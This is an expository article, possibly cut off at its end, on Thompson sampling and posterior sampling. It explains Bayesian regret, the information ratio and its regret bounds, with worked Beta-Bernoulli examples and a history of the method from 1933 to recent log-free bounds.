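# Posterior sampling and the information ratio: how Bayesian regret is bounded

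## Regret, priors and Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a rule for making repeated choices under uncertainty. An agent holds a probability distribution over hypotheses about its environment. It draws one hypothesis at random from that distribution, takes the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true, observes the result, updates the distribution and draws again. Writers tend to call the same rule posterior sampling when each hypothesis is more than a list of payoff rates, such as a full model of how the environment responds to a long sequence of actions.

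Thompson sampling is easy to state and in many problems takes little computation, but its performance is harder to analyze. Theorists measure performance by regret, the reward an agent loses because it does not know from the start which actions are best. They usually average regret over the agent's prior distribution of possible environments. The most widely applicable proofs relate the agent's losses to the information it gains while incurring them.

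### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses among $K$ actions, or arms, over a horizon of $T$ rounds. In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ the agent picks an arm $A_t$ and receives a random reward $R_t$ between 0 and 1. It sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The mean reward of arm $a$ is $r_\theta(a)$, where $\theta$ is the true environment, which is fixed but unknown. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website choosing among banner ads, where a click is a reward of 1 and no click is a reward of 0. In this Bernoulli bandit the environment is a list of click rates, $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K)$, and $r_\theta(a) = \theta_a$.

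A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state, which the agent's actions can change. The running example in Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, is an online shop: the state covers the customer and the contents of the cart, the action is the next product to suggest, and a suggestion affects both today's sale and the situation the shop faces next. An MDP $M$ has $S$ states, $K$ actions, a probability $P_M(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a mean reward $r_M(s,a)$. Interaction often comes in episodes of $H$ steps, after which the process starts afresh. A policy $\pi$ names an action for each state and each step of the episode, and its value is the reward it can expect over an episode:

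$$V^M_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_M\big(s_h, \pi(s_h,h)\big) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\right].$$

The optimal policy for $M$, written $\pi^M$, has the highest value from every starting state. A bandit is an MDP with one state and $H = 1$. In either setting, $\theta$ can stand for the unknown environment, and $M$ replaces it where states matter.

### Regret, and what to average it over

Let $A^*$ be the arm with the highest mean in the true environment. The regret of an algorithm over $T$ rounds is

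$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(A^*) - r_\theta(A_t) \,\big|\, \theta\big].$$

In an episodic MDP, the corresponding loss in episode $k$ is $V^M_{\pi^M}(s_1) - V^M_{\pi_k}(s_1)$, the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the policy the agent followed. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define regret using the noisy rewards the agent received, which gives the same expectation. The growth rate of regret matters most, because the average loss per round stays constant if regret is proportional to $T$ but shrinks to zero if regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

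This definition still depends on $\theta$, which nobody knows. The Bayesian way out is a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution that encodes belief before any data. After the agent has seen the history $h_t$ (all actions and rewards before round $t$), Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior $p(\theta \mid h_t)$ by multiplying the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observed rewards, then rescaling so that the weights sum to one. Three summary measures follow, with $\Theta$ the class of environments under consideration:

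$$\mathrm{BR}_T = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\big[\mathrm{Reg}_T(\theta)\big], \qquad \mathrm{WR}_T = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathrm{Reg}_T(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{MR}_T = \inf_{\text{algorithms}}\ \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathrm{Reg}_T(\theta).$$

$\mathrm{BR}_T$ is Bayesian regret, which is averaged over the prior. $\mathrm{WR}_T$ is worst-case or frequentist regret, with no averaging over environments. $\mathrm{MR}_T$ is minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve, so it is a property of the problem rather than of one algorithm. Usage varies, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls a bound of order $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$ for Thompson sampling "minimax". By the definitions above, it is a worst-case bound, and therefore also an upper bound on the minimax regret.

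Any worst-case regret bound over $\Theta$ is also a Bayesian regret bound for every prior on $\Theta$, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. The converse is false, because Bayesian regret can be small even when regret is large in environments with low prior probability. For example, if an algorithm has regret 10 in an environment with prior probability 0.99 and regret 1,000 in one with prior probability 0.01, its Bayesian regret is 19.9 but its worst-case regret is 1,000.

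Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, chose Bayesian regret, the weaker measure, for its generality. Earlier analyses of Thompson sampling fixed one convenient, uninformative prior and mostly dealt with arms that give no information about each other. Averaging over the prior let Russo and Van Roy prove results for arbitrary priors, which matters because much of the method's appeal is that it can use prior knowledge.

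### The algorithm, with numbers

In a bandit, each round of Thompson sampling has these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\hat\theta_t$ from the posterior $p(\theta \mid h_t)$.
2. Pull the arm that is best under it, $A_t \in \arg\max_a r_{\hat\theta_t}(a)$.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

For Bernoulli arms, the update is simple if beliefs are beta distributions. The distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ has density proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A success adds one to $\alpha$ and a failure adds one to $\beta$. The version in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts every arm at $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, the uniform distribution. If a reward falls between 0 and 1, the agent flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the reward,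 and counts heads as a success.

For example, an agent with uniform priors on two arms might have pulled arm 1 three times, with two successes and one failure, and never pulled arm 2. Its beliefs are then $\mathrm{Beta}(3,2)$ for arm 1, with mean 0.6, and $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ for arm 2, with mean 0.5. Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each arm from these beliefs and pulls the arm with the higher draw. Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of treating the draw as a simulated success or failure rather than a plausible success rate. The draw for arm 2 is uniform, so it exceeds any number $x$ between 0 and 1 with probability $1 - x$. The probability that it exceeds arm 1's draw, $\hat\theta_1$, is therefore the average of $1 - \hat\theta_1$, which is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The agent pulls arm 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.4.

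Similar integrals give the position after one more pull:

| Pull and result | Chance of that result | New belief about the arm | Chance that arm 2 is chosen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 succeeds | 0.6 | Beta(4,2) | 0.33 |
| Arm 1 fails | 0.4 | Beta(3,3) | 0.50 |
| Arm 2 succeeds | 0.5 | Beta(2,1) | 0.60 |
| Arm 2 fails | 0.5 | Beta(1,2) | 0.20 |

A single pull of the unfamiliar arm changes the choice probabilities far more than another pull of the familiar one. Whichever arm the agent pulls, the new probabilities average to 0.4 over the possible outcomes, because a coherent agent cannot expect evidence to change its beliefs in a direction known in advance.

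### The posterior-sampling identity

Nearly all the theory of the method grows out of one observation. Given the history, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat\theta_t \in \cdot \mid h_t) = \mathbb{P}(\theta \in \cdot \mid h_t).$$

The left side equals the posterior because the agent drew $\hat\theta_t$ from it, and the right side is the posterior by definition. Given the history, the sampled and true environments are independent draws from the same distribution, but they usually differ. The identity requires the agent's prior to be the distribution over which the analyst averages, and the agent to sample from the exact posterior.

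It follows that $\mathbb{P}(A_t = a \mid h_t) = \mathbb{P}(A^* = a \mid h_t)$, provided the agent breaks ties the same way in both cases. The agent pulls each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is the best, hence the older name "probability matching". In the example, the agent pulls arm 2 with probability 0.4, which is also the posterior probability that arm 2 is better.

A less obvious consequence does most of the work in proofs. Any function of $\theta$ that the history fixes has the same expected value when $\hat\theta_t$ replaces $\theta$. Apply this to the function "mean reward of the best arm". For the true environment its value is $r_\theta(A^*)$, and for the sampled one it is $r_{\hat\theta_t}(A_t)$, since the agent pulls the arm that is best in the sample. Therefore

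$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(A^*) - r_\theta(A_t) \mid h_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\hat\theta_t}(A_t) - r_\theta(A_t) \mid h_t\big].$$

The left side compares the pulled arm with an arm that the agent cannot identify. The right side is the gap between the reward that the sample predicted for the pulled arm and that arm's average reward. Pulling the arm yields data about this gap, so the gap should close with experience. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) makes the episode-by-episode version of this step central to its analysis of MDPs. In its algorithm, PSRL, the agent samples a whole model and follows that model's optimal policy for an episode.

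The better of the two arms above has an expected success rate of 0.70. Thompson sampling has an expected success rate of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.56$, so its expected regret in the round is 0.14.

### Greedy and Bayes-optimal choice

A greedy agent pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean. In the same round it would pull arm 1, with expected regret of $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$. This is less than the expected regret of Thompson sampling, and no rule can do better in a single round. Over many rounds, however, the greedy agent can do badly, because it returns to arm 2 only if the posterior mean of arm 1 drops below that of arm 2. If arm 1 really succeeds 60% of the time, this may never happen, even if arm 2 succeeds 90% of the time.

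Russo and colleagues simulated this failure with three arms of success rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, over ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each. A greedy agent that tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice will keep pulling it, because its estimated success rate settles near 0.7 while the untried arms stay at their prior mean of 0.5. The greedy agent's regret per round did not fall to zero. By the end, Thompson sampling was pulling the best arm in the vast majority of runs.

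Random exploration is a cruder cure. Russo and colleagues consider an agent that has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. An agent that occasionally picks an arm at random spends as many experiments on the second arm, which is almost certainly inferior, as on the third, which might be the best. Thompson sampling assigns the three arms probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. (The tutorial prints $\mathrm{Beta}(4,6)$ for the third arm, which would give roughly 0.10. The stated counts and the stated probabilities both fit $\mathrm{Beta}(3,4)$.)

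The Bayes-optimal policy, not Thompson sampling, has the lowest Bayesian regret of any algorithm, because it maximises expected total reward over the whole horizon. It treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state and plans for how they will change. In the two-arm example with two rounds left, starting with arm 1 and continuing optimally yields 1.20 in expectation, against 1.13 for starting with arm 2, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 with certainty. With ten rounds left, trying arm 2 once and then staying with whichever arm has the higher mean yields 6.2, against 6.0 for pulling arm 1 throughout, so trying arm 2 is worthwhile. Thompson sampling pulls arm 2 with probability 0.4 in both cases, and would do so even in the last round, when there are no later choices for the information to improve.

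The Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute. Ten Bernoulli arms admit about $5 \times 10^{21}$ different tallies of successes and failures after a hundred rounds, and a planner that works backwards from the horizon has to value every one it might reach. John Gittins found a shortcut for independent arms with discounted rewards, but it does not carry over to MDPs in general. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, described the optimal choice over an infinite horizon as requiring an intractable integral over courses of action. Osband and colleagues state that PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal solution, so the case for posterior sampling has to rest on a bound showing that it loses little reward.

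### From 1933 to the revival of 2011

*On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933) introduced the idea for choosing between two treatments. Thompson, who worked in the Department of Pathology at Yale, was interested in planning research and saw no objection to using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action required before more can be collected". Researchers then largely ignored the method for decades, apart from several independent rediscoveries. In 2000, Strens extended the method to MDPs, drawing one hypothesis per trial and keeping it for the whole trial so that exploration would not change direction at every step. The method attracted wide interest only around 2011, much of it after *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, in which Chapelle and Li, who worked at Yahoo, described it as "surprisingly unpopular in the literature".

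The main comparison was with upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which pull the arm with the highest statistically plausible mean. In simulated Bernoulli bandits with 10 or 100 arms, Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB, and its advantage grew when feedback was delayed. In a million-step test with ten items that were occasionally replaced, UCB's regret was 2.65 times that of Thompson sampling under immediate feedback (24,145 against 9,105) and 3.82 times when feedback arrived every thousand steps. Because Thompson sampling randomises its choices, it is less likely to keep making the same mistake between updates than a deterministic rule such as UCB, which repeats its choice until new data arrive.

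The advertising experiment used real page visits and 66,373 real ads, with simulated clicks. The algorithm handled about 13,000 visits an hour for four days, choosing each time among the eligible ads (1,364 on average) and updating its model hourly. Regret in click-through rate was 3.81% for Thompson sampling, 4.14% for the best-tuned version of LinUCB (a UCB method that uses features of the user and the ad), 5.00% for a purely greedy rule and 31.95% for random choice. Halving the spread of the sampled weights lowered Thompson sampling's regret slightly, to 3.72%, so the standard rule explored a little too much for this horizon. In the Bernoulli simulations, however, the same kind of narrowing occasionally produced runs with very large regret. The greedy rule did surprisingly well, perhaps because the changing stream of visitors forced it to explore. The simulated clicks came from a logistic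 model of the same form as the one the algorithms were fitting, which made every method look better than it would have if the model form had been wrong.

The news experiment used real clicks from Yahoo's front page. For seven days in June 2009, Yahoo showed a random fraction of visitors an article picked uniformly from a pool of around twenty, which produced more than 34 million randomised events. This randomisation let Chapelle and Li evaluate each algorithm offline without bias. They varied the delay before the model updated. UCB performed well with a ten-minute delay but got markedly worse as the delay grew, and at one hour Thompson sampling did significantly better than the alternatives. These results are informative about practice at large web companies, but Chapelle and Li had no finite-time regret bound for Thompson sampling and listed one as future work.

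### Measuring what the agent learns

The bounds that came a few years later use three quantities from information theory, which Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, brought to bear on the problem. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ measures uncertainty about it:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(X) = -\sum_x \mathbb{P}(X = x) \ln \mathbb{P}(X = x).$$

It is zero when one value is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ values are equally likely. In the two-arm example the unknown of interest is $A^*$, the identity of the better arm, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Its entropy is 0.673, just under the maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.)

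Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same. If arm 2 fails, the probabilities for $A^*$ move from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.8, 0.2)$, and the divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.092. Swapping the two beliefs gives 0.105, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions.

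Mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the fall in the entropy of $X$ that an agent can expect from observing $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathrm{Ent}(X) - \mathrm{Ent}(X \mid Y),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy that remains afterwards. Pulling arm 2 leaves an entropy of 0.673 after a success and 0.500 after a failure, 0.587 on average, so the pull carries 0.086 nats of information about which arm is better. The same number comes from averaging the divergence between new and old beliefs over the two results, and proofs switch freely between the two forms. Another pull of arm 1 carries only 0.014.

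Thompson sampling chooses between the two pulls with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Its expected information gain in the round is therefore 0.043 nats, about three times the greedy agent's, and its expected regret is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the greedy agent. The information ratio measures this tradeoff as the square of the expected regret divided by the expected information gain.

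## Independent arms: bounding regret by information gained

In the two-armed example, Thompson sampling has an information ratio of $0.14^2/0.043 \approx 0.46$. The greedy agent's ratio is higher, about 0.72, because it learns so little. For a bandit with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy defined the ratio round by round, from whatever the agent believes after the history $h_t$:

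$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{g_t}, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(A^*) - r_\theta(A_t) \mid h_t\big], \qquad g_t = I_t\big(A^*; (A_t, R_t)\big).$$

$\Delta_t$ is the expected regret in round $t$, and $g_t$ is the information about $A^*$ that the agent expects to gain in that round. The subscript on $I_t$ means all probabilities come from the posterior at $h_t$. If the ratio is small, the agent can have large regret only in rounds where it expects to learn a lot about which arm is best.

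The information ratio uses squared regret because small differences between arms are disproportionately hard to detect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 is about 0.02, while between 0.51 and 0.50 it is about 0.0002. Shrinking the gap tenfold cuts the regret from a mistake by a factor of ten, but it cuts the information from each pull by a factor of about a hundred. Squared regret shrinks at the same rate as information, so the ratio can stay bounded however close the arms are.

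### From the ratio to a regret bound

Suppose that $\Gamma_t \le \bar\Gamma$ in every round and after every history. A bound on Bayesian regret then takes four steps.

1. Add up the regret. Averaging over histories gives $\mathrm{BR}_T = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Delta_t$. By the definition of the ratio, $\Delta_t = \sqrt{\Gamma_t\, g_t}$, so $\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t \sqrt{g_t}$.
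2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A sum of $T$ square roots is at most the square root of $T$ times the sum, so $\mathbb{E}\sum_t \sqrt{g_t} \le \sqrt{T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t g_t}$. The two sides are equal when every round yields the same amount of information.
3. Apply the chain rule for mutual information. Write $Z_t = (A_t, R_t)$. The average of $g_t$ over histories is $I(A^*; Z_t \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_{t-1})$, what round $t$ adds to the earlier rounds. These increments sum to $I(A^*; Z_1, \dots, Z_T)$, the information in the whole record.
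4. Cap the total. That information equals $\mathrm{Ent}(A^*) - \mathrm{Ent}(A^* \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_T)$. Entropy is never negative, so the total is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)$, the agent's uncertainty about the best arm before the first pull.

Together the steps give

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma \;\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)\; T}.$$

No step depends on how the agent picks its arms, so the inequality holds for any algorithm, with that algorithm's ratio. It also holds with the average of the expected ratios over the $T$ rounds in place of the maximum. Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021) prove and use this version in *A Bit Better?*.

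The bound is useless if the information ratio is infinite, as it can be for a greedy agent. Suppose the agent knows that arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.6 and has a uniform prior on arm 2's success probability. A greedy agent always pulls arm 1 and learns nothing, so its ratio is infinite. Its expected regret is 0.08 per round, or 800 over 10,000 rounds. Thompson sampling pulls arm 2 with probability 0.4 in the first round. Its expected regret in that round is higher, at 0.12, but it gains 0.051 nats of information, so its ratio is 0.28.

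### Why Thompson sampling's ratio is at most K/2

Fix a history and drop the subscript $t$. Let $p_a$ be the posterior probability that arm $a$ is best and $\mu_a$ its posterior mean reward. Let $\mu_{a|b}$ be the posterior mean reward of arm $a$ given that arm $b$ is best.

Probability matching makes both halves of the ratio tractable. The best arm's expected reward is $\sum_a p_a \mu_{a|a}$ whatever the algorithm. Thompson sampling also pulls arm $a$ with probability $p_a$, and given the history its random draw is independent of the truth, so its own expected reward is $\sum_a p_a \mu_a$. Subtracting,

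$$\Delta = \sum_a p_a\,(\mu_{a|a} - \mu_a).$$

In the two-armed example, learning that arm 1 is best would raise its expected success rate from 0.60 to 0.667, and learning that arm 2 is best would raise its rate from 0.50 to 0.75. The regret is $0.6 \times 0.067 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.14$, as before.

The choice of arm carries no information about $A^*$ by itself, because it depends only on the history and on the agent's private randomness. All the information comes from the reward. Let $R_a$ be the reward that arm $a$ would yield. Averaging over the arm pulled, and writing mutual information as an average divergence,

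$$g = \sum_a p_a\, I(A^*; R_a) = \sum_{a,b} p_a\, p_b\, D\big(P(R_a \mid A^* = b)\,\big\|\,P(R_a)\big).$$

Pinsker's inequality connects the divergences in $g$ to the differences of means in $\Delta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, it implies

$$(\mu_{a|b} - \mu_a)^2 \le \tfrac12\, D\big(P(R_a \mid A^* = b)\,\big\|\,P(R_a)\big).$$

If the identity of the best arm makes a large difference to the mean reward of arm $a$, then rewards from arm $a$ must be informative about which arm is best. Cauchy–Schwarz, applied this time across the $K$ arms, completes the proof:

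$$\Delta^2 \;\le\; K\sum_a p_a^2(\mu_{a|a}-\mu_a)^2 \;\le\; K\sum_{a,b} p_a p_b(\mu_{a|b}-\mu_a)^2 \;\le\; \frac{K}{2}\,g.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and the last is Pinsker's. The middle one adds the terms with $b \ne a$, which are squares and so nonnegative. Dividing by $g$ gives $\Gamma \le K/2$. If $g$ is zero, the inequalities imply that $\Delta$ is zero too, so Thompson sampling can never get stuck incurring regret while gaining no information, as the greedy agent did.

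In the two-armed example, the four quantities in the chain are 0.0196, 0.0232, 0.0413 and 0.0428. Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight here. Most of the slack comes from the middle step, from 0.0232 to 0.0413, which is the main reason the true ratio is 0.46 while its upper bound is 1.

Putting $K/2$ into the general bound gives

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, K\; \mathrm{Ent}(A^*)\; T}.$$

Neither proof assumes independent arms, but a ratio that grows with $K$ is hard to avoid when the arms are independent, because pulling one arm yields no data about the rewards of the others. When the arms are related, the ratio can be far below $K/2$. In the extreme case where every pull reveals the reward each arm would have given, Russo and Van Roy show that the ratio is at most $1/2$ for any number of arms.

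### What prior knowledge is worth

Take $K = 10$ arms and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. If the agent thinks each arm equally likely to be the best, the entropy of $A^*$ is $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ nats and the bound is $\sqrt{5 \times 2.303 \times 10{,}000} \approx 339$, or 0.034 per round. Now suppose that past data put probability 0.9 on one arm and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine. The entropy is

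$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{9} \approx 0.095 + 0.450 = 0.545 \text{ nats},$$

and the bound falls to about 165. The prior has removed about three quarters of the uncertainty about which arm is best, and because entropy enters under a square root, that roughly halves the guaranteed regret.

Most of the 0.545 nats comes from the nine unlikely arms. The agent is nearly sure that the favourite is best, but if it isn't, the agent has no idea which of the others is. An agent that always pulled the favourite would have expected regret of at most 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over the whole run. For horizons shorter than about 270 rounds, this crude bound is lower than the one for Thompson sampling.

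Russo and Van Roy distinguish "hard" knowledge, which rules hypotheses out, from "soft" knowledge, which makes some more likely than others. Almost all earlier regret bounds depended only on hard knowledge, so they did not improve when a company had historical data about which ads tend to do well. The entropy term makes the bound depend on soft knowledge too. Hard knowledge can reduce both the entropy and $K$. If the agent knows that eight of the ten arms cannot be best, the entropy of $A^*$ is at most $\ln 2$, and Thompson sampling never pulls those eight, so $K$ drops to 2. The bound is then about 83, compared with 186 for the same entropy and $K = 10$.

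The bound depends on the agent's uncertainty about which arm is best, not about the environment as a whole. An agent may be very unsure how much each of ten ads earns and still be confident about which one earns most. Russo and Van Roy contrast this with a 2013 bound by Li for a related family of algorithms. Li's bound grows with the horizon as $T^{2/3}$ and uses the entropy of the prior over mean rewards, which is never smaller than the entropy of the best arm $A^*$ and can be much larger.

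The proofs work from any posterior, so the bound also applies partway through a run, with the agent's current entropy in place of the prior's. In the two-armed example, the expected regret over the next hundred rounds is at most $\sqrt{0.673 \times 100} \approx 8.2$. If the agent pulls arm 2 and it fails, the entropy falls to 0.500 and the bound for the following hundred rounds falls to 7.1. As the agent becomes certain of the best arm, the bound on its remaining regret goes to zero.

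These results are averages over the prior. In the ten-arm case with a favourite, a Bayesian regret of 165 is compatible with regret of up to 1,650 in the tenth of environments where the favourite is not the best arm. The improvement from 339 to 165 also depends on the 0.9 being right, meaning that the favourite is the best arm in nine out of ten problems like this one.

### The surplus logarithm

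With a uniform prior over the best arm, the bound is $\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\ln K}$. The best general lower bound does not have the logarithm. For any $K$ and $T$, there is a prior under which every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$. Either Thompson sampling has more regret than necessary, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{\ln K}$, or the analysis is loose.

The analysis is loose. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, had already shown that for any prior at all, Thompson sampling satisfies

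$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le 14\sqrt{KT}.$$

Their proof uses no information theory. It begins by giving each arm an index $B_t(a)$ that the history fixes. By the posterior-sampling identity, $B_t(A_t)$ and $B_t(A^*)$ have the same expectation, so the regret in a round splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(A^*) - B_t(A^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[B_t(A_t) - r_\theta(A_t)\big].$$

The left-hand part is large only if the index underrates the best arm, and the right-hand part only if it overrates the arm the agent pulls. In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy had used this split with standard upper confidence bounds and obtained $5\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. Bubeck and Liu substituted a more careful index, borrowed from an algorithm called MOSS:

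$$B_t(a) = \hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{\ln_+\!\big(T/(K N_a)\big)}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward so far from arm $a$, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $\ln_+$ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. The bonus for uncertainty vanishes once an arm has had its equal share of the rounds, $T/K$ pulls, which is 1,000 in the ten-arm example. With this index, underrating the best arm contributes at most $6\sqrt{KT}$ over the run and overrating the pulled arm at most $7.6\sqrt{KT}$. The index appears only in the proof, and the agent never computes it.

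This settles how regret scales with $K$ and $T$ for the worst prior, but the constant is large. At $K = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$ the bound is about 4,430, compared with 339 from the information ratio. Bubeck and Liu's bound is smaller only when $\tfrac12\ln K$ exceeds 196, which requires more than $10^{170}$ arms. It is also the same for every prior, so a good prior does not lower it.

Bubeck and Liu also found a case in which prior knowledge reduces regret far more than the entropy bound implies. Two arms have means $\mu^*$ and $\mu^* - \Delta$, and the agent knows both numbers but not which arm has which. The entropy of $A^*$ is $\ln 2$, so the information-ratio bound still grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Yet a version of Thompson sampling designed for this problem has regret of at most $\Delta + 578/\Delta$ however long it runs. Since the agent knows the better arm's mean, it can learn which arm is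 better by pulling either one, and the probability of choosing the wrong arm falls exponentially fast. The expected number of mistakes therefore stays bounded, though other priors that give $A^*$ the same entropy can be much harder.

Removing the logarithm within the information-theoretic method took a different measure of information. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, noticed that the general bound needs very little from entropy. Let $F$ be a convex function, called a potential, of the probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ that each arm is best. The Bregman divergence from old beliefs $p$ to new beliefs $q$ is the gap between $F$ and its tangent:

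$$D_F(q, p) = F(q) - F(p) - \nabla F(p)\cdot(q - p).$$

A coherent agent's new beliefs average to its old ones, so the tangent term cancels in expectation, and the expected divergence in a round is the expected rise in $F$. These rises telescope over the run, so their sum is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of $F$. The rest of the proof holds with this divergence as the information gain. Choosing $F(p) = \sum_a p_a\ln p_a$, which is minus the entropy, gives the original bound.

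The choice that removes the logarithm is $F(p) = -2\sum_a\sqrt{p_a}$, known as the Tsallis entropy potential. It equals $-2$ when the agent is certain and $-2\sqrt{K}$ when all arms are equally likely, so the total rise is less than $2\sqrt{K}$. To bound the ratio, let $d_a$ be the Hellinger distance between the distributions that the agent assigns to arm $a$'s reward before and after learning that $a$ is best, so that $d_a^2$ is the integral of the squared difference between the square roots of their densities. The change in the mean reward is at most $d_a$. Under Thompson sampling, the expected divergence $g^F$ is at least $\sum_a p_a^{3/2}d_a^2$. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

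$$\Delta \le \sum_a p_a^{1/4}\cdot p_a^{3/4}d_a \le \Big(\sum_a \sqrt{p_a}\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_a p_a^{3/2}d_a^2\Big)^{1/2} \le K^{1/4}\sqrt{g^F},$$

so the new ratio is at most $\sqrt{K}$. Multiplying $\sqrt{K}$ by $2\sqrt{K}$ gives $2K$, and the regret bound is $\sqrt{2KT}$.

This improves on $\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\ln K}$ once $\ln K$ exceeds 4, which means 55 arms or more. For ten arms the original bound is better, especially with an informative prior:

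| Bound at $K = 10$, $T = 10{,}000$ | Uniform over the best arm | 0.9 on one arm |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 339 | 165 |
| Square-root potential, from its actual starting value | 370 | 238 |
| $\sqrt{2KT}$ | 447 | 447 |
| Bubeck and Liu | 4,427 | 4,427 |

The square-root potential was motivated by mirror descent, a standard algorithm in online optimisation that also needs a potential. The same two choices of potential give mirror descent bounds with and without the logarithm. Zimmert and Lattimore (2019), in *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*, proved that standard estimates of mirror descent's stability also bound the information ratio. This connection matters most for guarantees that do not average over a prior.

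Devraj and colleagues asked whether the logarithm is due to a defect in Shannon's measure or only in the proof. They studied a family of bandits in which one arm, chosen uniformly at random, succeeds with probability $p + \varepsilon$ and all the others with probability $p$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, every policy has a Shannon ratio of at least $K/20$ in some round. A bound that multiplies the largest ratio by $\ln K$ therefore keeps the logarithm for every policy.

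The ratio is of order $K$ early on, when each pull tests one candidate out of $K$, but it falls as the agent's belief concentrates on a few arms. For Thompson sampling on this family, Devraj and colleagues prove that the ratio in round $t$ is at most 8, whatever $K$ is, with probability at least $1 - \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{8K/t}$. In rounds where it is higher, the expected regret is still at most $\varepsilon$. Summing the regret over both kinds of round gives a bound of $\sqrt{8T\ln K} + 2\sqrt{8KT}$, which is at most $6\sqrt{2KT}$. A proof based on Shannon information can therefore avoid the surplus factor by tracking how the ratio changes over time, though so far this has been shown only for this family.

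Their simulations also suggest that the choice of measure matters for the proofs but hardly affects the agent's performance. They compared two versions of information-directed sampling, a rule that picks its action probabilities to minimise the ratio. One version used Shannon's measure and the other used the square-root potential. At 100 arms and two million rounds, the regret bounds for the two versions differ by about 1,500, but the measured regrets were within statistical error of each other.

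### Is the ratio only regret restated?

Bounding regret in terms of the information ratio $\Gamma_t$ may look circular, because the ratio has regret in its numerator. Writing regret as $\sqrt{\Gamma_t\, g_t}$ divides by $g_t$ and then multiplies by it again.

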